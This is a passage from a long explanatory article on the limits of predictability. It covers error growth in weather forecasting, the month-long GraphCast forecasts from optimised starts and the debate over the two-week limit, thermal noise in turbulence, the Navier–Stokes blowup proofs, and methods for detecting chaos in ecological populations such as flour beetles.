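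Researchers have tested this in simulated two-dimensional flow, which has a k^(−5/3) spectrum at scales larger than the stirring scale. *Predictability of the energy cascade in 2D turbulence* describes error that grows exponentially while it is small compared with the eddies at the stirring scale, then more slowly and algebraically. *Statistical predictability in two-dimensional turbulence* identifies the second phase as the expected straight-line growth, during which the error spreads to larger and larger eddies. The early growth is exponential because these flows have a smallest active scale, whereas Lorenz's sum includes ever smaller eddies.

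### Three stages of growth in the atmosphere

Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2007 that errors in real weather grow in three stages, rather than simply passing from smaller eddies to larger ones (summarised by Selz and Craig). The first stage takes place in convection, the rising of warm, moist air in showers and thunderstorms. Condensing water releases heat, and tiny errors grow so fast that within 6 to 12 hours, two forecasts that started almost the same have their clouds in unrelated places. In the second stage, gravity waves (ripples in the air's layers, with gravity as the restoring force) and air flowing out of the cloud tops carry the errors away from the storms. The disturbed air then adjusts towards geostrophic balance, the state in which pressure differences and the effect of the Earth's rotation offset each other. In the third stage, the errors grow with the large weather systems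 until they reach the planetary scale.

Selz and Craig simulated the start of this process with ICON, a physics-based model of the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They used a 2.5-kilometre grid, fine enough to simulate large storm clouds directly. They started five runs from the weather of 26 June 2021, with differences a thousand times smaller than the current uncertainty about initial conditions. They then measured the kinetic energy of the differences in wind between the runs. This energy grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly where rain was falling. After about two days, its growth settled to a doubling about once a day.

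Cutting the wind error by a factor of a thousand cuts its energy by a factor of a million. If the energy then doubled once a day throughout, the cut would extend the forecast by 20 days. In the simulation, the error's energy grew 100,000-fold within half a day, reaching a tenth of its value before the cut, although most of it was then in much smaller structures than the errors in today's forecasts.

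Coarser versions of ICON, with grids of 20 to 80 kilometres, showed the same pattern with somewhat slower early growth. These grids are too coarse to simulate storm clouds directly, so the models use an approximate formula instead. The fast first stage therefore does not depend on one particular way of computing convection.

Present forecasts hardly show the first two stages because their initial errors are already so large that the third begins at once. Forecasters have therefore been able to benefit from better observations for decades without reaching Lorenz's limit.

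### Estimates of the limit

The best-known forecast limit, two weeks, predates Lorenz's 1969 argument. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. Extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks. But if the doubling time stays at five days, an error grows only about sevenfold in two weeks, and initial data ten times more accurate would have extended the limit by another 17 days. Charney's number could therefore only be a practical limit for data of a certain quality, though meteorologists came to treat it as intrinsic.

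Later estimates come mostly from twin experiments, in which researchers run the same model twice from almost identical states and measure how long the runs take to become as different as they will ever be. Because the same model produces both the forecast and the simulated weather, the forecast has no model error. Judt (2018 and 2020) and Selz (2019) ran such experiments with convection-permitting models. According to Vonich and Hakim, the errors levelled off at 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

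Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that a tenfold cut in today's initial errors would extend forecast skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Selz and colleagues (2022) estimated that the butterfly effect, in which errors spread up from small scales, outweighs the direct growth of large-scale errors once the initial error falls to about 10% of its present size. The next tenfold improvement will therefore extend forecasts at roughly the usual rate, and later ones will add less and less.

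These numbers measure different things. Fifteen days is how long forecasts stay useful after a definite improvement in the data, and 17 days is when a forecast with a nearly perfect start loses all skill. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts also changes the limit, because it cancels some of the random error. Vonich and Hakim cite about 23 days for ensemble forecasts. Two weeks is best read as a typical horizon for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes, give or take several days.

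In a series of papers from 2022 to 2024, Shen and co-authors objected that Lorenz's 1969 model cannot supply such a number. As Vonich and Hakim report the objection, the model illustrates chaotic growth well but omits baroclinic processes, by which cyclones draw energy from the temperature contrast between warm and cold air, and dissipation, the loss of energy to friction. Both affect how fast the growth occurs. Lorenz himself acknowledged this weakness in 1996.

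The objection is right about the 1969 model, and it rules out using that model's timings as measurements. It has less force against the later estimates, which come from models with cyclones, friction and clouds. In those models too, smaller initial errors grow faster, and the limits are about 15 to 20 days. It remains uncertain how well the models represent the atmosphere. Even a 2.5-kilometre grid leaves out nearly all of the turbulence in Lorenz's sum, and a twin experiment measures the predictability of the model, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one gust changed. Vonich and Hakim themselves dispute the two-week limit, based on experiments with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model.

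### Viscosity and the smallest eddies

Lorenz's sum includes ever smaller eddies, but in a real fluid, viscosity (internal friction) smooths out the smallest ones. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, give typical values for the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. The largest eddies there are a kilometre wide, move at 3.4 metres per second and turn over in about five minutes. These values imply that the smallest eddies are about half a millimetre wide and turn over in a fiftieth of a second.

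David Ruelle argued that the smallest eddies determine the largest Lyapunov exponent of a turbulent flow because they change fastest. With a Lyapunov time of a fiftieth of a second, the single-rate formula gives about 0.3 seconds before an error of one part in a million ruins a forecast. That may be true of half-millimetre eddies, but a kilometre-wide eddy stays predictable for longer. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* compares this approach with Lorenz's. It supports Lorenz's main point that the horizon for the large eddies stays the same however small the smallest eddies are, but finds his law for the growth of the error in between too rough.

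As long as the flow stays smooth, viscosity strictly removes the intrinsic limit. Once the initial error is smaller than the motion of the smallest eddies, it grows at a single exponential rate, so each additional decimal digit of precision in the initial state extends the forecast by a fixed time. At Ruelle's rate, that time is about a twentieth of a second. Predicting the kilometre-wide eddies for five more minutes would require about 6,600 more digits.

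### Noise from molecules

No one could measure those digits, because the random motion of the air's molecules alters the flow at decimal places well before the 6,600th. In most engineering problems this thermal noise is too weak to matter. Bandak and colleagues asked whether turbulence could amplify it enough to affect the largest eddies, and how soon.

They explain the amplification by spontaneous stochasticity: a deterministic system keeps behaving randomly even as the noise that disturbs it shrinks towards zero. A comparison of two equations shows how this can happen. In ordinary chaos δ = δ₀e^(λt), so at any fixed time the error goes to zero as δ₀ does. In turbulence, let ℓ be the size of the largest eddies that the error has reached. It grows at about the speed of those eddies, which is proportional to ℓ^(1/3):

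dℓ/dt = Aℓ^(1/3), with the solution ℓ^(2/3) = ℓ₀^(2/3) + (2/3)At.

As ℓ₀ approaches zero in this equation, ℓ at any later time t approaches (2At/3)^(3/2), not zero. If ℓ₀ is exactly zero, the equation has more than one solution, because ℓ can stay at zero forever or start to grow at any moment. The equation is then deterministic in form but does not determine a single future.

The Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can also have many solutions from one rough starting state. A real flow always has some viscosity and some noise. As its Reynolds number Re (a measure of how strong the large motions are compared with viscosity) increases, both become relatively weaker and the flow comes closer to obeying the Euler equations. In a spontaneously stochastic flow, the noise still determines which solution occurs, provided that it does not vanish too fast as Re increases. Bandak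 and colleagues estimate the threshold strength as e^(−√Re). For the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, Re is about 230 million, which puts the threshold near 10⁻⁶⁶⁰⁰. Thermal noise is far above it, with a strength of about 10⁻³⁹ on their dimensionless scale.

To test this, they needed Reynolds numbers far above about 500, the most that a full simulation of a fluid with thermal noise can reach. They instead used a shell model, which represents all the eddies of a given size by one complex number, with each size half the one before. They ran it many times from exactly the same starting state, changing only the random noise.

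The runs diverged. As the Reynolds number increased, the spread of velocities at a given size settled to a fixed distribution instead of shrinking to a single value. Two different forms of noise led to the same distribution, and the spread was 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the direct effect of thermal noise at that size. For eddies larger than about 10 centimetres, the time until they became random was

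t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3),

where ε is the rate at which the turbulence loses energy per kilogram of air. This is 3.4 turnover times, with the same power of ℓ as in Lorenz's argument. It comes to about 2 seconds for a 10-centimetre eddy and 17 minutes for a kilometre-wide one. The strength of the noise does not appear in the formula. A perfect record of every gust would still leave a forecaster with nothing but probabilities after that time, and so would cooling the air to weaken the noise a little.

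The result has two weaknesses. A shell model represents the exchange of energy between eddies of different sizes but not their positions in space, and Bandak and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their finding holds beyond this model. They also chose starting states with rough motion at all sizes, because from a smooth start they would have had to wait for the roughness to develop. The second weakness seems less serious because the atmosphere is already turbulent.

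### What the Navier–Stokes proofs change

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid with viscosity. In a blowup, a smooth three-dimensional flow develops infinite speeds in a finite time. Whether this can happen was until recently one of the great open problems of mathematics. In 2024, Palmer linked this problem to whether the equations have a strict predictability limit.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proved that blowup can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force. In September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the proof had passed a check in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. In November, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced a proof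 by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster that blowup can also happen in a fluid with no outside force. That proof also has a version in Lean.

For predictability, the important question is whether the equations allow one continuation of the flow after a blowup or several. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) distinguishes these possibilities. If there are several continuations, even an exact initial condition does not determine the future. Proving that blowup occurs does not settle which possibility is true. Albritton, Brué and Colombo had earlier constructed different flows that start from rest under the same force, but that force is singular at the first instant.

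Until a blowup occurs, the solution is smooth and unique, and a small enough initial error stays small over any fixed period that ends before the blowup. The proofs therefore do not establish Lorenz's limit. They don't undermine it either, because his argument requires a wide range of eddy sizes, not infinite speeds. Air cannot reach an infinite speed. As OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains, a singularity marks the point where the equations stop describing a real fluid and one would have to follow its individual particles.

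## Whether machine-learning weather models extend the horizon

The estimates of how many days ahead weather can be predicted come from physics-based models, which solve the equations of fluid motion step by step. Since 2023, forecasters have also had machine-learning models, which are neural networks trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim used one of these, GraphCast, to produce forecasts that stayed close to the real weather for about a month, and they concluded that the two-week limit may be wrong. Selz and Craig tested GraphCast and five similar models and concluded that physics-based models are more reliable for estimating this limit.

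### How a learned model steps forward

Training a machine-learning weather model requires many examples of one state of the atmosphere leading to the next. Most developers take them from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model.

The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used has a grid of one degree, about 110 kilometres at the equator. Each state consists of temperature, humidity, wind and the height of the pressure surfaces at 13 levels, plus a few values at the ground. The network takes two states six hours apart and computes the next one, six hours later. It then repeats the calculation with the two newest states, so a ten-day forecast needs 40 steps. GraphCast contains no equations of motion. Its developers adjusted its 36.7 million parameters to minimise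 the squared error between its predictions and ERA5 for 1979 to 2015.

Pangu-Weather takes a single atmospheric state on a quarter-degree grid as input. It has four separate networks, which step forward by 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The 24-hour network normally covers most of the forecast period, because shorter steps make the forecast less accurate.

Machine-learning weather models trained to minimize squared error tend to produce forecasts that are smoother than real weather. If a storm could end up in either of two places, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, a weak storm spread over both places. A smoother forecast can therefore have a lower error without containing any more information.

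### How far ahead forecasts are useful now

Forecasters often measure skill by the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted departures from normal weather with the observed ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and by convention a forecast stops being useful when its score falls below 0.6.

Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, used a threshold for wind errors that roughly corresponds to a score of 0.6. By that measure, ECMWF's physics-based model is useful for 7 days in the middle latitudes. A perfect model with today's initial errors would reach 8.5 days, and the intrinsic limit is 13 days. A better model alone can add only a day or two, and the other four or five days would have to come from better initial conditions. On a stricter measure, ECMWF's forecasts gained only 1.1 days between 2002 and 2018, and just a quarter or so of that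 gain came from better observations. Hakim, Vonich and Snyder (2025), in *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*, quote a 2022 estimate by Selz and colleagues that forecasts would take 40 to 50 years to reach the limit at the recent rate of improvement.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather gives useful forecasts out to 9.3 days. They scored the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, about five and a half kilometres up. This height is easier to predict than wind, so the result does not show that Pangu-Weather beats the 8.5 days of a perfect model. Craig and Selz think learned models have already closed much of the gap between ECMWF's model and a perfect one.

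Hurricane forecasts show the gain most clearly. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reported that, in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the company's learned model predicted a storm's path and strength three days ahead as accurately as earlier models had done two days ahead, although its data had a resolution of only 28 kilometres. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives error figures for the 2026 season up to 6 September, compiled by a former branch chief of the US National Hurricane Center. DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than every other publicly available model in the comparison, and beat the center's official forecasts by up to 30% at five days. It predicted storm strength only as well as the center did, and a method that combines and corrects several models did better than both.

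The comparison did not include ECMWF's physics-based model or its learned one. In 2025 the learned ECMWF model predicted storm tracks better than the physics-based one, but its strength forecasts were worse than simple climatology. A correction introduced in August cut its strength errors by a factor of three when ECMWF tested it on the 2025 storms. The 2026 results are also weighted towards the Pacific, since the whole season had 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific and only 10 in the Atlantic (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). One of the Atlantic storms, Hurricane Isaias, hit the Florida Panhandle in early October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the right stretch of coast from the start.

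These are large improvements in the practical limit. They are little evidence of where the intrinsic limit lies, because five-day forecasts could improve whether the atmosphere's limit is two weeks or two months.

### A start found with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim wanted to know how long GraphCast could stay accurate from the best possible initial condition. They searched for that initial condition using the weather that followed. A neural network is a chain of simple operations, so a computer can calculate how each number in the initial condition affects the forecast error many days later. The search went like this:

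1. Run GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 state x.
2. Compare the forecast with ERA5 at every six-hour step, and combine the squared errors into one number, the loss L.
3. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient ∂L/∂x, which gives the change in L for a small change in each number of x.
4. Replace x with x − η ∂L/∂x, where η is a small step size, so that the loss falls.
5. Repeat up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the improved start.

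They lengthened the forecast gradually because this kind of search gets stuck easily when it has to fit several weeks at once.

They did this for 732 initial states, two for each day of 2020, and fitted each one to the following 14 days. At ten days, the squared error was 86% lower on average than in forecasts from the unaltered ERA5 states. The smallest improvement was 77%. For 61 of the initial states they extended the fit to 32 days, and those forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as the ordinary ones were on day 5. For the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant until day 33.

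The changes to the initial conditions were small, about the size of the errors meteorologists expect in any reanalysis. Temperatures about a kilometre and a half up typically changed by a third of a degree. But the longer fits needed high numerical precision. A small error in GraphCast doubles about once a day, so a correction meant for day 20 must start out about a million times smaller than its eventual effect, a difference of 20 binary digits. Single-precision numbers have only 24, and Vonich and Hakim had to switch to double precision to fit more than two weeks.

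They also used their own definition of predictability, the lead time after which no change to the initial condition improves the forecast. Unlike the twin experiments behind the usual estimates, this definition can be applied to the real atmosphere, but the resulting limit depends on the model, and finding it requires knowing the weather that followed.

Two checks support the result as a description of GraphCast. To rule out blurring, the study measured how strongly the forecasts departed from normal weather. For most variables the departures were about as strong as in ERA5, although humidity became smoother, and after 25 to 30 days the departures were too strong. The study also repeated the procedure for 12 forecast starts with MERRA-2, a separate reanalysis, and the improvement was as large or slightly larger. The gain therefore does not come from scoring GraphCast against its own training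 data.

Another worry was that the search might exploit quirks of the network, much as a tiny change to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it. Vonich and Hakim reply that ten times as many repetitions brought no appreciable improvement, and that the average correction makes physical sense. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon data suggest that ERA5 underestimates part of this flow. But adding the average correction to every start reduced the error by only 1 to 2%, so nearly all of the 86% reduction comes from corrections specific to a single start.

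Vonich and Hakim then ran Pangu-Weather from the initial conditions they had optimized for GraphCast. On day four, the corrections cut GraphCast's error by 62% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. Part of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two corrected states, ignores vertical wind, and needs the data on a finer grid. Vonich and Hakim nevertheless accept that the optimized initial conditions partly compensate for GraphCast's own faults. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, they found similar improvements in both models and concluded that such faults were not important, but the larger sample does not support that conclusion.

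### Learned models without a butterfly effect

Selz and Craig tested whether learned models reproduce the butterfly effect. They gave the models the same tiny initial differences as ICON, 0.1% of today's uncertainty in initial conditions, and looked for six signs of the effect. The errors should at first grow much faster than in ordinary forecasts. They should appear where it is raining, and their pattern should differ from that of ordinary forecast errors. They should be largest at the smallest scales the model can represent and spread mainly through diverging winds, such as the outflow from the tops of storms. Finally, the forecast horizon should level off as the initial error shrinks.

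To test the last sign, they used ten sizes of initial error, ran the models for 45 days, and recorded when the differences in wind reached a quarter of their maximum energy. In ICON, the horizon lengthened steadily as the error shrank to about a tenth of today's. Below that, it lengthened less and less, levelling off at 12 to 13 days. The 2.5-kilometre version of ICON needed too much computing for this test, so the 12-to-13-day limit comes from runs on grids of 20 to 80 kilometres.

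None of the learned models showed all six signs. Besides GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, Selz and Craig tested Aurora, a much larger network; FourCastNet, which represents the atmosphere as a sum of waves; GenCast, which generates random samples of possible weather; and NeuralGCM, which solves the fluid equations for the large-scale flow and learns the rest. Some results depended on whether the model ran on a CPU or a GPU.

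| Model | Fast early growth | Horizon as the initial error shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Yes, where it rains | Levels off at 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | No | Keeps growing |
| GraphCast on a GPU | Yes, from numerical noise | Levels off at about 15 days |
| GraphCast on a CPU; NeuralGCM on a GPU | Yes, from numerical noise | Levels off at about 17 days |
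| FourCastNet on a GPU; GenCast | Weak, from numerical noise | Starts to level off only for the tiniest errors |

The noise probably comes from rounding. These models calculate with reduced precision on graphics processors, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences that Selz and Craig introduced. The errors were spread across the globe with no relation to rain, and they disappeared when FourCastNet and NeuralGCM ran on a CPU. The limits of 15 and 17 days therefore reflect the computer's arithmetic rather than the atmosphere's limit. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found a similar gap in four recent probabilistic models. Their errors do spread to larger scales, but the models struggle to reproduce the rapid growth at the beginning.

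Selz and Craig blame the training data, because the six models differ in size and design but all learned from reanalyses or similar reconstructions of the atmosphere. The errors in these reconstructions are as large as today's uncertainty about the atmosphere's true state, and a thousand times larger than the differences in the experiment. The training data can therefore barely be used to distinguish two states that close together, and a network that minimizes squared error should give both nearly the same forecast, the average of the possible outcomes.

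Hassanzadeh and colleagues also attribute the problem to the training data, but to a different flaw. They trained networks on a simple system of slow and fast variables designed by Lorenz, whose training data contain no observational error. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, failed to reproduce the fast error growth, as the weather models do, while those trained on the full data reproduced it but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse. Leaving out small and fast motions is therefore enough to remove the butterfly effect, even if the data are otherwise exact. This may also explain why learned models forecast so well. They learn the average influence of the small scales without simulating them, so small-scale errors cannot grow.

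Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather. When they ran its 1-hour network continuously, small errors grew fast, and the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the simple system. The 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, so its own errors have more chances to accumulate, and errors did not always grow fastest where it rained. The researchers do not claim that their result shows the real butterfly effect.

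The flaw hardly matters for daily forecasts, because current errors in the initial conditions are about ten times larger than the level at which the butterfly effect becomes dominant. After about two days, errors in all the learned models grew at nearly the same rate as in ICON. Selz and Craig mention possible exceptions, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America and tropical cyclones that turn into mid-latitude storms.

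### What the month-long forecasts show

Vonich and Hakim suggest that the missing butterfly effect may not be a flaw. If errors in small eddies hardly affect the large-scale flow, a model without small eddies can still reproduce large-scale predictability correctly. They argue that, on the conventional view, no initial condition should produce a skillful forecast beyond two weeks, yet they repeatedly found initial conditions that did.

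This argument is flawed because a start chosen in hindsight can compensate for disturbances that no forecaster could have known. Take the angle-doubling map, with the angle measured in turns, and suppose an unobserved disturbance adds a random kick of at most 0.001 at each step. A forecaster who knows the exact start but not the kicks can be wrong by as much as 0.001 × (2ⁿ − 1) after n steps. That is more than a tenth of a turn by step 7, and no better measurement of the start would help. But shadowing works for these kicks just as it does for rounding errors. Once the kicks have happened, there is a slightly shifted start from which plain doubling stays within 0.001 of the real path forever. That start works only because its later digits depend on the later kicks. By Vonich and Hakim's definition, this system has no limit of predictability, although no forecaster could predict it reliably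 for more than about six steps.

In the atmosphere, the small eddies that GraphCast leaves out could act like these kicks. Hakim and colleagues described the optimized starts as the beginnings of shadowing trajectories. Following the weather for a month is still an achievement for GraphCast, because no start would let a poor model do it. In most systems, changing the start cannot cancel every kind of disturbance, but the example shows that a month of shadowing is compatible with a two-week limit on forecasting.

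The timing of the errors supports the same conclusion. The 27.5 days of useful skill all lie within the 32 days of weather that the search had used. In the forecasts fitted to 14 days, errors began to grow at the ordinary rate as soon as the fitted period ended, and the advantage over the ordinary forecasts was gone by about day 30, 16 days after the end of that period. In the forecasts fitted to 32 days, the advantage lasted only about five days beyond the fitted period.

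In November, Vonich and Hakim tested how far their result depends on the initial condition (*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, 2026). They left the ERA5 initial condition unchanged and adjusted GraphCast separately for each of 36 forecasts. Adjusting the network through about 90,000 numbers, equivalent to 0.25% of its parameters, cut the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as changing the initial condition did. Using only 1,536 numbers cut it by 71%. Because these adjustments left any errors in the ERA5 initial condition in place, a large drop in forecast error does not prove that the search has found a more accurate initial condition.

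They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. The search could change the initial condition only if the change improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise it could only adjust GraphCast. Averaged over ten days, the new initial condition alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31%, down from 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, up from 14%. The improvement that the two models share is the best candidate for a real correction of the initial condition, though both models learned from ERA5 and may share some of its faults. It is also modest, since making the error 21% smaller extends a forecast by about 16 hours if the energy of an error doubles once a day.

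Adjusting GraphCast separately for each forecast day reduced the error further, and Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that this makes their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result less certain. They do not settle where meaningful shadowing ends and overfitting (matching the chance details of one stretch of weather) begins.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides. It argues that the two-week limit applies to the full state of the atmosphere, while slow, large-scale patterns stay predictable for longer. Its formula gives the longer horizon by leaving out the directions in which errors grow fastest. This works only if errors in those directions do not spread into the slow patterns, and Lorenz argued that they do. They did spread in the simple system that Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied, where small errors in the slow variables grew as fast as those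 in the fast ones.

The conventional limit also has weaknesses, since Selz and Craig's estimate of 12 to 13 days describes the ICON model run on fairly coarse grids. It is still better supported than a limit of a month or more, because the optimized initial conditions would be possible under either limit.

### Experiments that could decide

Vonich and Hakim mention testing the optimized starts in physics-based models as future work. A suitable model would be one that simulates storm clouds directly, such as ICON on its 2.5-kilometre grid. If the starts are closer to the true state of the atmosphere, ICON's forecasts should improve as well. If they mostly compensate for GraphCast's faults, or encode later disturbances, the improvement should be small and short-lived. On a smaller scale, *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) reports that disturbances optimized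 for five-day cyclone forecasts in a learned model, FuXi, developed in much the same way in a physics-based model, WRF.

The test would require a lot of computation, and only a success would give a clear result. The optimized initial conditions contain no detail finer than about 100 kilometres, so ICON would first need time to develop realistic storms. ICON also has faults of its own, and its forecast might diverge from the real weather within ten days even with perfect initial conditions, so a failure would prove little. An accurate forecast well beyond two weeks would be hard to reconcile with the conventional limit.

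A cleaner test would replace the real atmosphere with a long ICON run on the 2.5-kilometre grid. Researchers could measure the predictability horizon of this simulated weather with twin experiments, then retrain GraphCast on ICON's output and search for initial conditions from which its forecasts stay close to the long run, as Vonich and Hakim did with ERA5. If the ICON runs diverged after two weeks but GraphCast's forecasts stayed close to the original run for a month, the month-long forecasts of real weather would not be evidence against the two-week limit. If GraphCast's forecasts departed from the original at about the time the ICON runs diverged, its success with real weather would suggest that the atmosphere is more predictable than ICON.

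## Detecting chaos in animal, plant and microbe populations

Unlike meteorologists, who know the equations that air obeys and measure the atmosphere throughout the day, an ecologist may have only one count a year of one species and no agreed equations. Before estimating a forecast horizon for such a population, the ecologist has to find out whether it is chaotic.

In the 1970s the ecologist Robert May showed that very simple population equations can be chaotic, which raised the possibility that real populations are too. The best known of these equations is the logistic map, x′ = rx(1 − x). In *Estimating Chaos and Complex Dynamics in an Insect Population*, Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (2001) summarise how the population changes as the birth rate rises, going from extinction to a steady level, then to cycles of two, four and eight generations, and finally to chaos. In the logistic map,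 the steady level lasts until r = 3, and chaos begins near r = 3.57. The swings come from crowding, because a large generation leaves few surviving offspring and the small generation that follows leaves many.

Ecologists had often blamed irregular swings in population on outside disturbances such as bad weather. May's equations offered chaos as a second explanation, but the two can produce records that look alike. In the logistic map at r = 4, the correlation between one generation and the next is exactly zero, so a linear regression is as useless for prediction as it would be on a list of random numbers. Yet on a plot of each value against the next, all the points fall on a single parabola, which can be used to predict the next generation from the current one.

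In real records, counting errors and chance variation in births, deaths and weather blur that curve. Many records have only a few dozen points. The next count usually depends on other species as well, so plotting it against the last count may not produce a curve at all.

### How to test a record for chaos

The first step is to account for species that nobody counted. Suppose next year's hare population x′ depends on this year's hares x and foxes y through the rule x′ = x(3 − x − y), and the record contains only hares. If the hares go from 1 to 1.5 (in some convenient unit), the foxes in the first year must have numbered 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. The foxes' own rule then gives their number in the second year, which determines the third count of hares. Two successive hare counts therefore give the same information as one hare count and one fox count from the same year.

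To use this idea without knowing the rules, ecologists replace the single value x_t with a list of lagged values, (x_t, x_{t−1}, x_{t−2}, …), and treat the list as the state. The mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 that, for nearly all deterministic systems, a long enough list is equivalent to the full state.

The next step is to estimate the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate. The direct method is to find pairs of moments in the record with similar states, follow each pair forward, and plot the logarithm of the distance between the states against time. The initial slope is the estimate of the exponent. However, random disturbances also drive similar states apart, and this method includes that separation in the estimate.

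The Jacobian method first fits a model f that predicts the next value from the lagged ones. The slope of f at each point of the record is the factor by which the model multiplies a small error there. With a single lag,

λ ≈ average of ln |f′(x_t)| over the record.

When the model uses several lags, the slopes at each step form a matrix called the Jacobian, and the ecologist multiplies the matrices from successive steps together. Random disturbances mostly end up in the model's residual errors rather than in λ, but the accuracy of λ depends on how good the fitted model is.

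Another test measures how forecast accuracy changes as ecologists predict a population's size further and further ahead. Accuracy falls if the population is chaotic, but stays level if the population follows a regular cycle and the only errors are in counting. Accuracy also falls in a linear system repeatedly disturbed by random shocks, so ecologists must check that a nonlinear model predicts better than the best linear one.

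Tanya Rogers, Bethany Johnson and Stephan Munch measured how often such methods go wrong. They were preparing a survey of wild populations, published in 2022, which the Lenfest Ocean Program's *Chaos is Not Rare in Natural Ecosystems* summarises. They generated artificial records from 37 chaotic, periodic and random models, made them about as short and noisy as real ones, and tried six methods on them:

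| Method | What it examines | Chaotic records missed | Other records called chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian exponent | Error growth in a fitted model | 29% | 4% |
| Recurrence quantification | How the record returns to earlier states | 37% | 13% |
| Permutation entropy | The variety of rank orders among successive values | 26% | 18% |
| Direct exponent | Separation of similar states in the data | 8% | 66% |
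| Horizontal visibility | A network built from the record | 62% | 10% |
| Chaos decision tree | A series of tests, one after another | 73% | 2% |

The researchers discarded the last three methods, each of which had one error rate above 50%. These rates apply to the 37 models and may differ for real populations. The forecast test has no comparable figure.

### Beetles, microbes and plankton in the laboratory

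Laboratory experiments avoid much of the noise. The flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* eats its own eggs and pupae, and this cannibalism makes its population dynamics nonlinear. Dennis and colleagues describe it with three equations for the numbers of larvae L, pupae P and adults A, where a prime means the count two weeks later:

L′ = bA exp(−c₁L − c₂A)
P′ = (1 − m)L
A′ = P exp(−cA) + (1 − d)A

Here b is the number of larvae each adult would produce if there were no cannibalism, and m and d are the death rates of larvae and adults. The exponentials are the chances of not being eaten. The constant c measures how readily adults eat pupae. In undisturbed cultures c is about 0.005, so a pupa living among ten adults has a 95% chance of not being eaten, but at c = 0.35 that chance would fall to 3%.

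Costantino and colleagues, from the same group, reported the first results in 1997. They kept 24 cultures in half-pint milk bottles, each with 20 grams of food, and counted every beetle every two weeks for 80 weeks. They left three cultures alone. In the others, they added or removed adults at each count to hold the adult death rate at 96% and to imitate one of seven values of c between 0 and 1. At that death rate, the fitted equations predicted a steady level at c = 0, chaos at 0.25 and 0.35, and a three-step cycle at 1. The counts scattered around the predicted patterns.

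In 2001 the group tested how certain the finding of chaos was by refitting the equations with a better description of the random births and deaths. They then simulated 2,000 repetitions of the experiment and refitted the equations to each. At c = 0.35, over 83% of the fits were chaotic, and the rest were long cycles that would have been hard to distinguish from chaos with 40 counts. But the treatment at c = 0.25 turned out to be an eight-step cycle, with a positive exponent in only 6 of the 2,000 fits. The treatment at c = 0.05, which the first analysis had classed as an eight-step cycle, was chaotic in the best fit, though with wide uncertainty.

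The equations explained at least 90% of the variation in the counts. The beetle experiment is therefore good evidence that a real animal population can become chaotic in the way a population equation predicts. It is weaker evidence about wild populations, because the experimenters had to set the death rate and the recruitment of new adults themselves.

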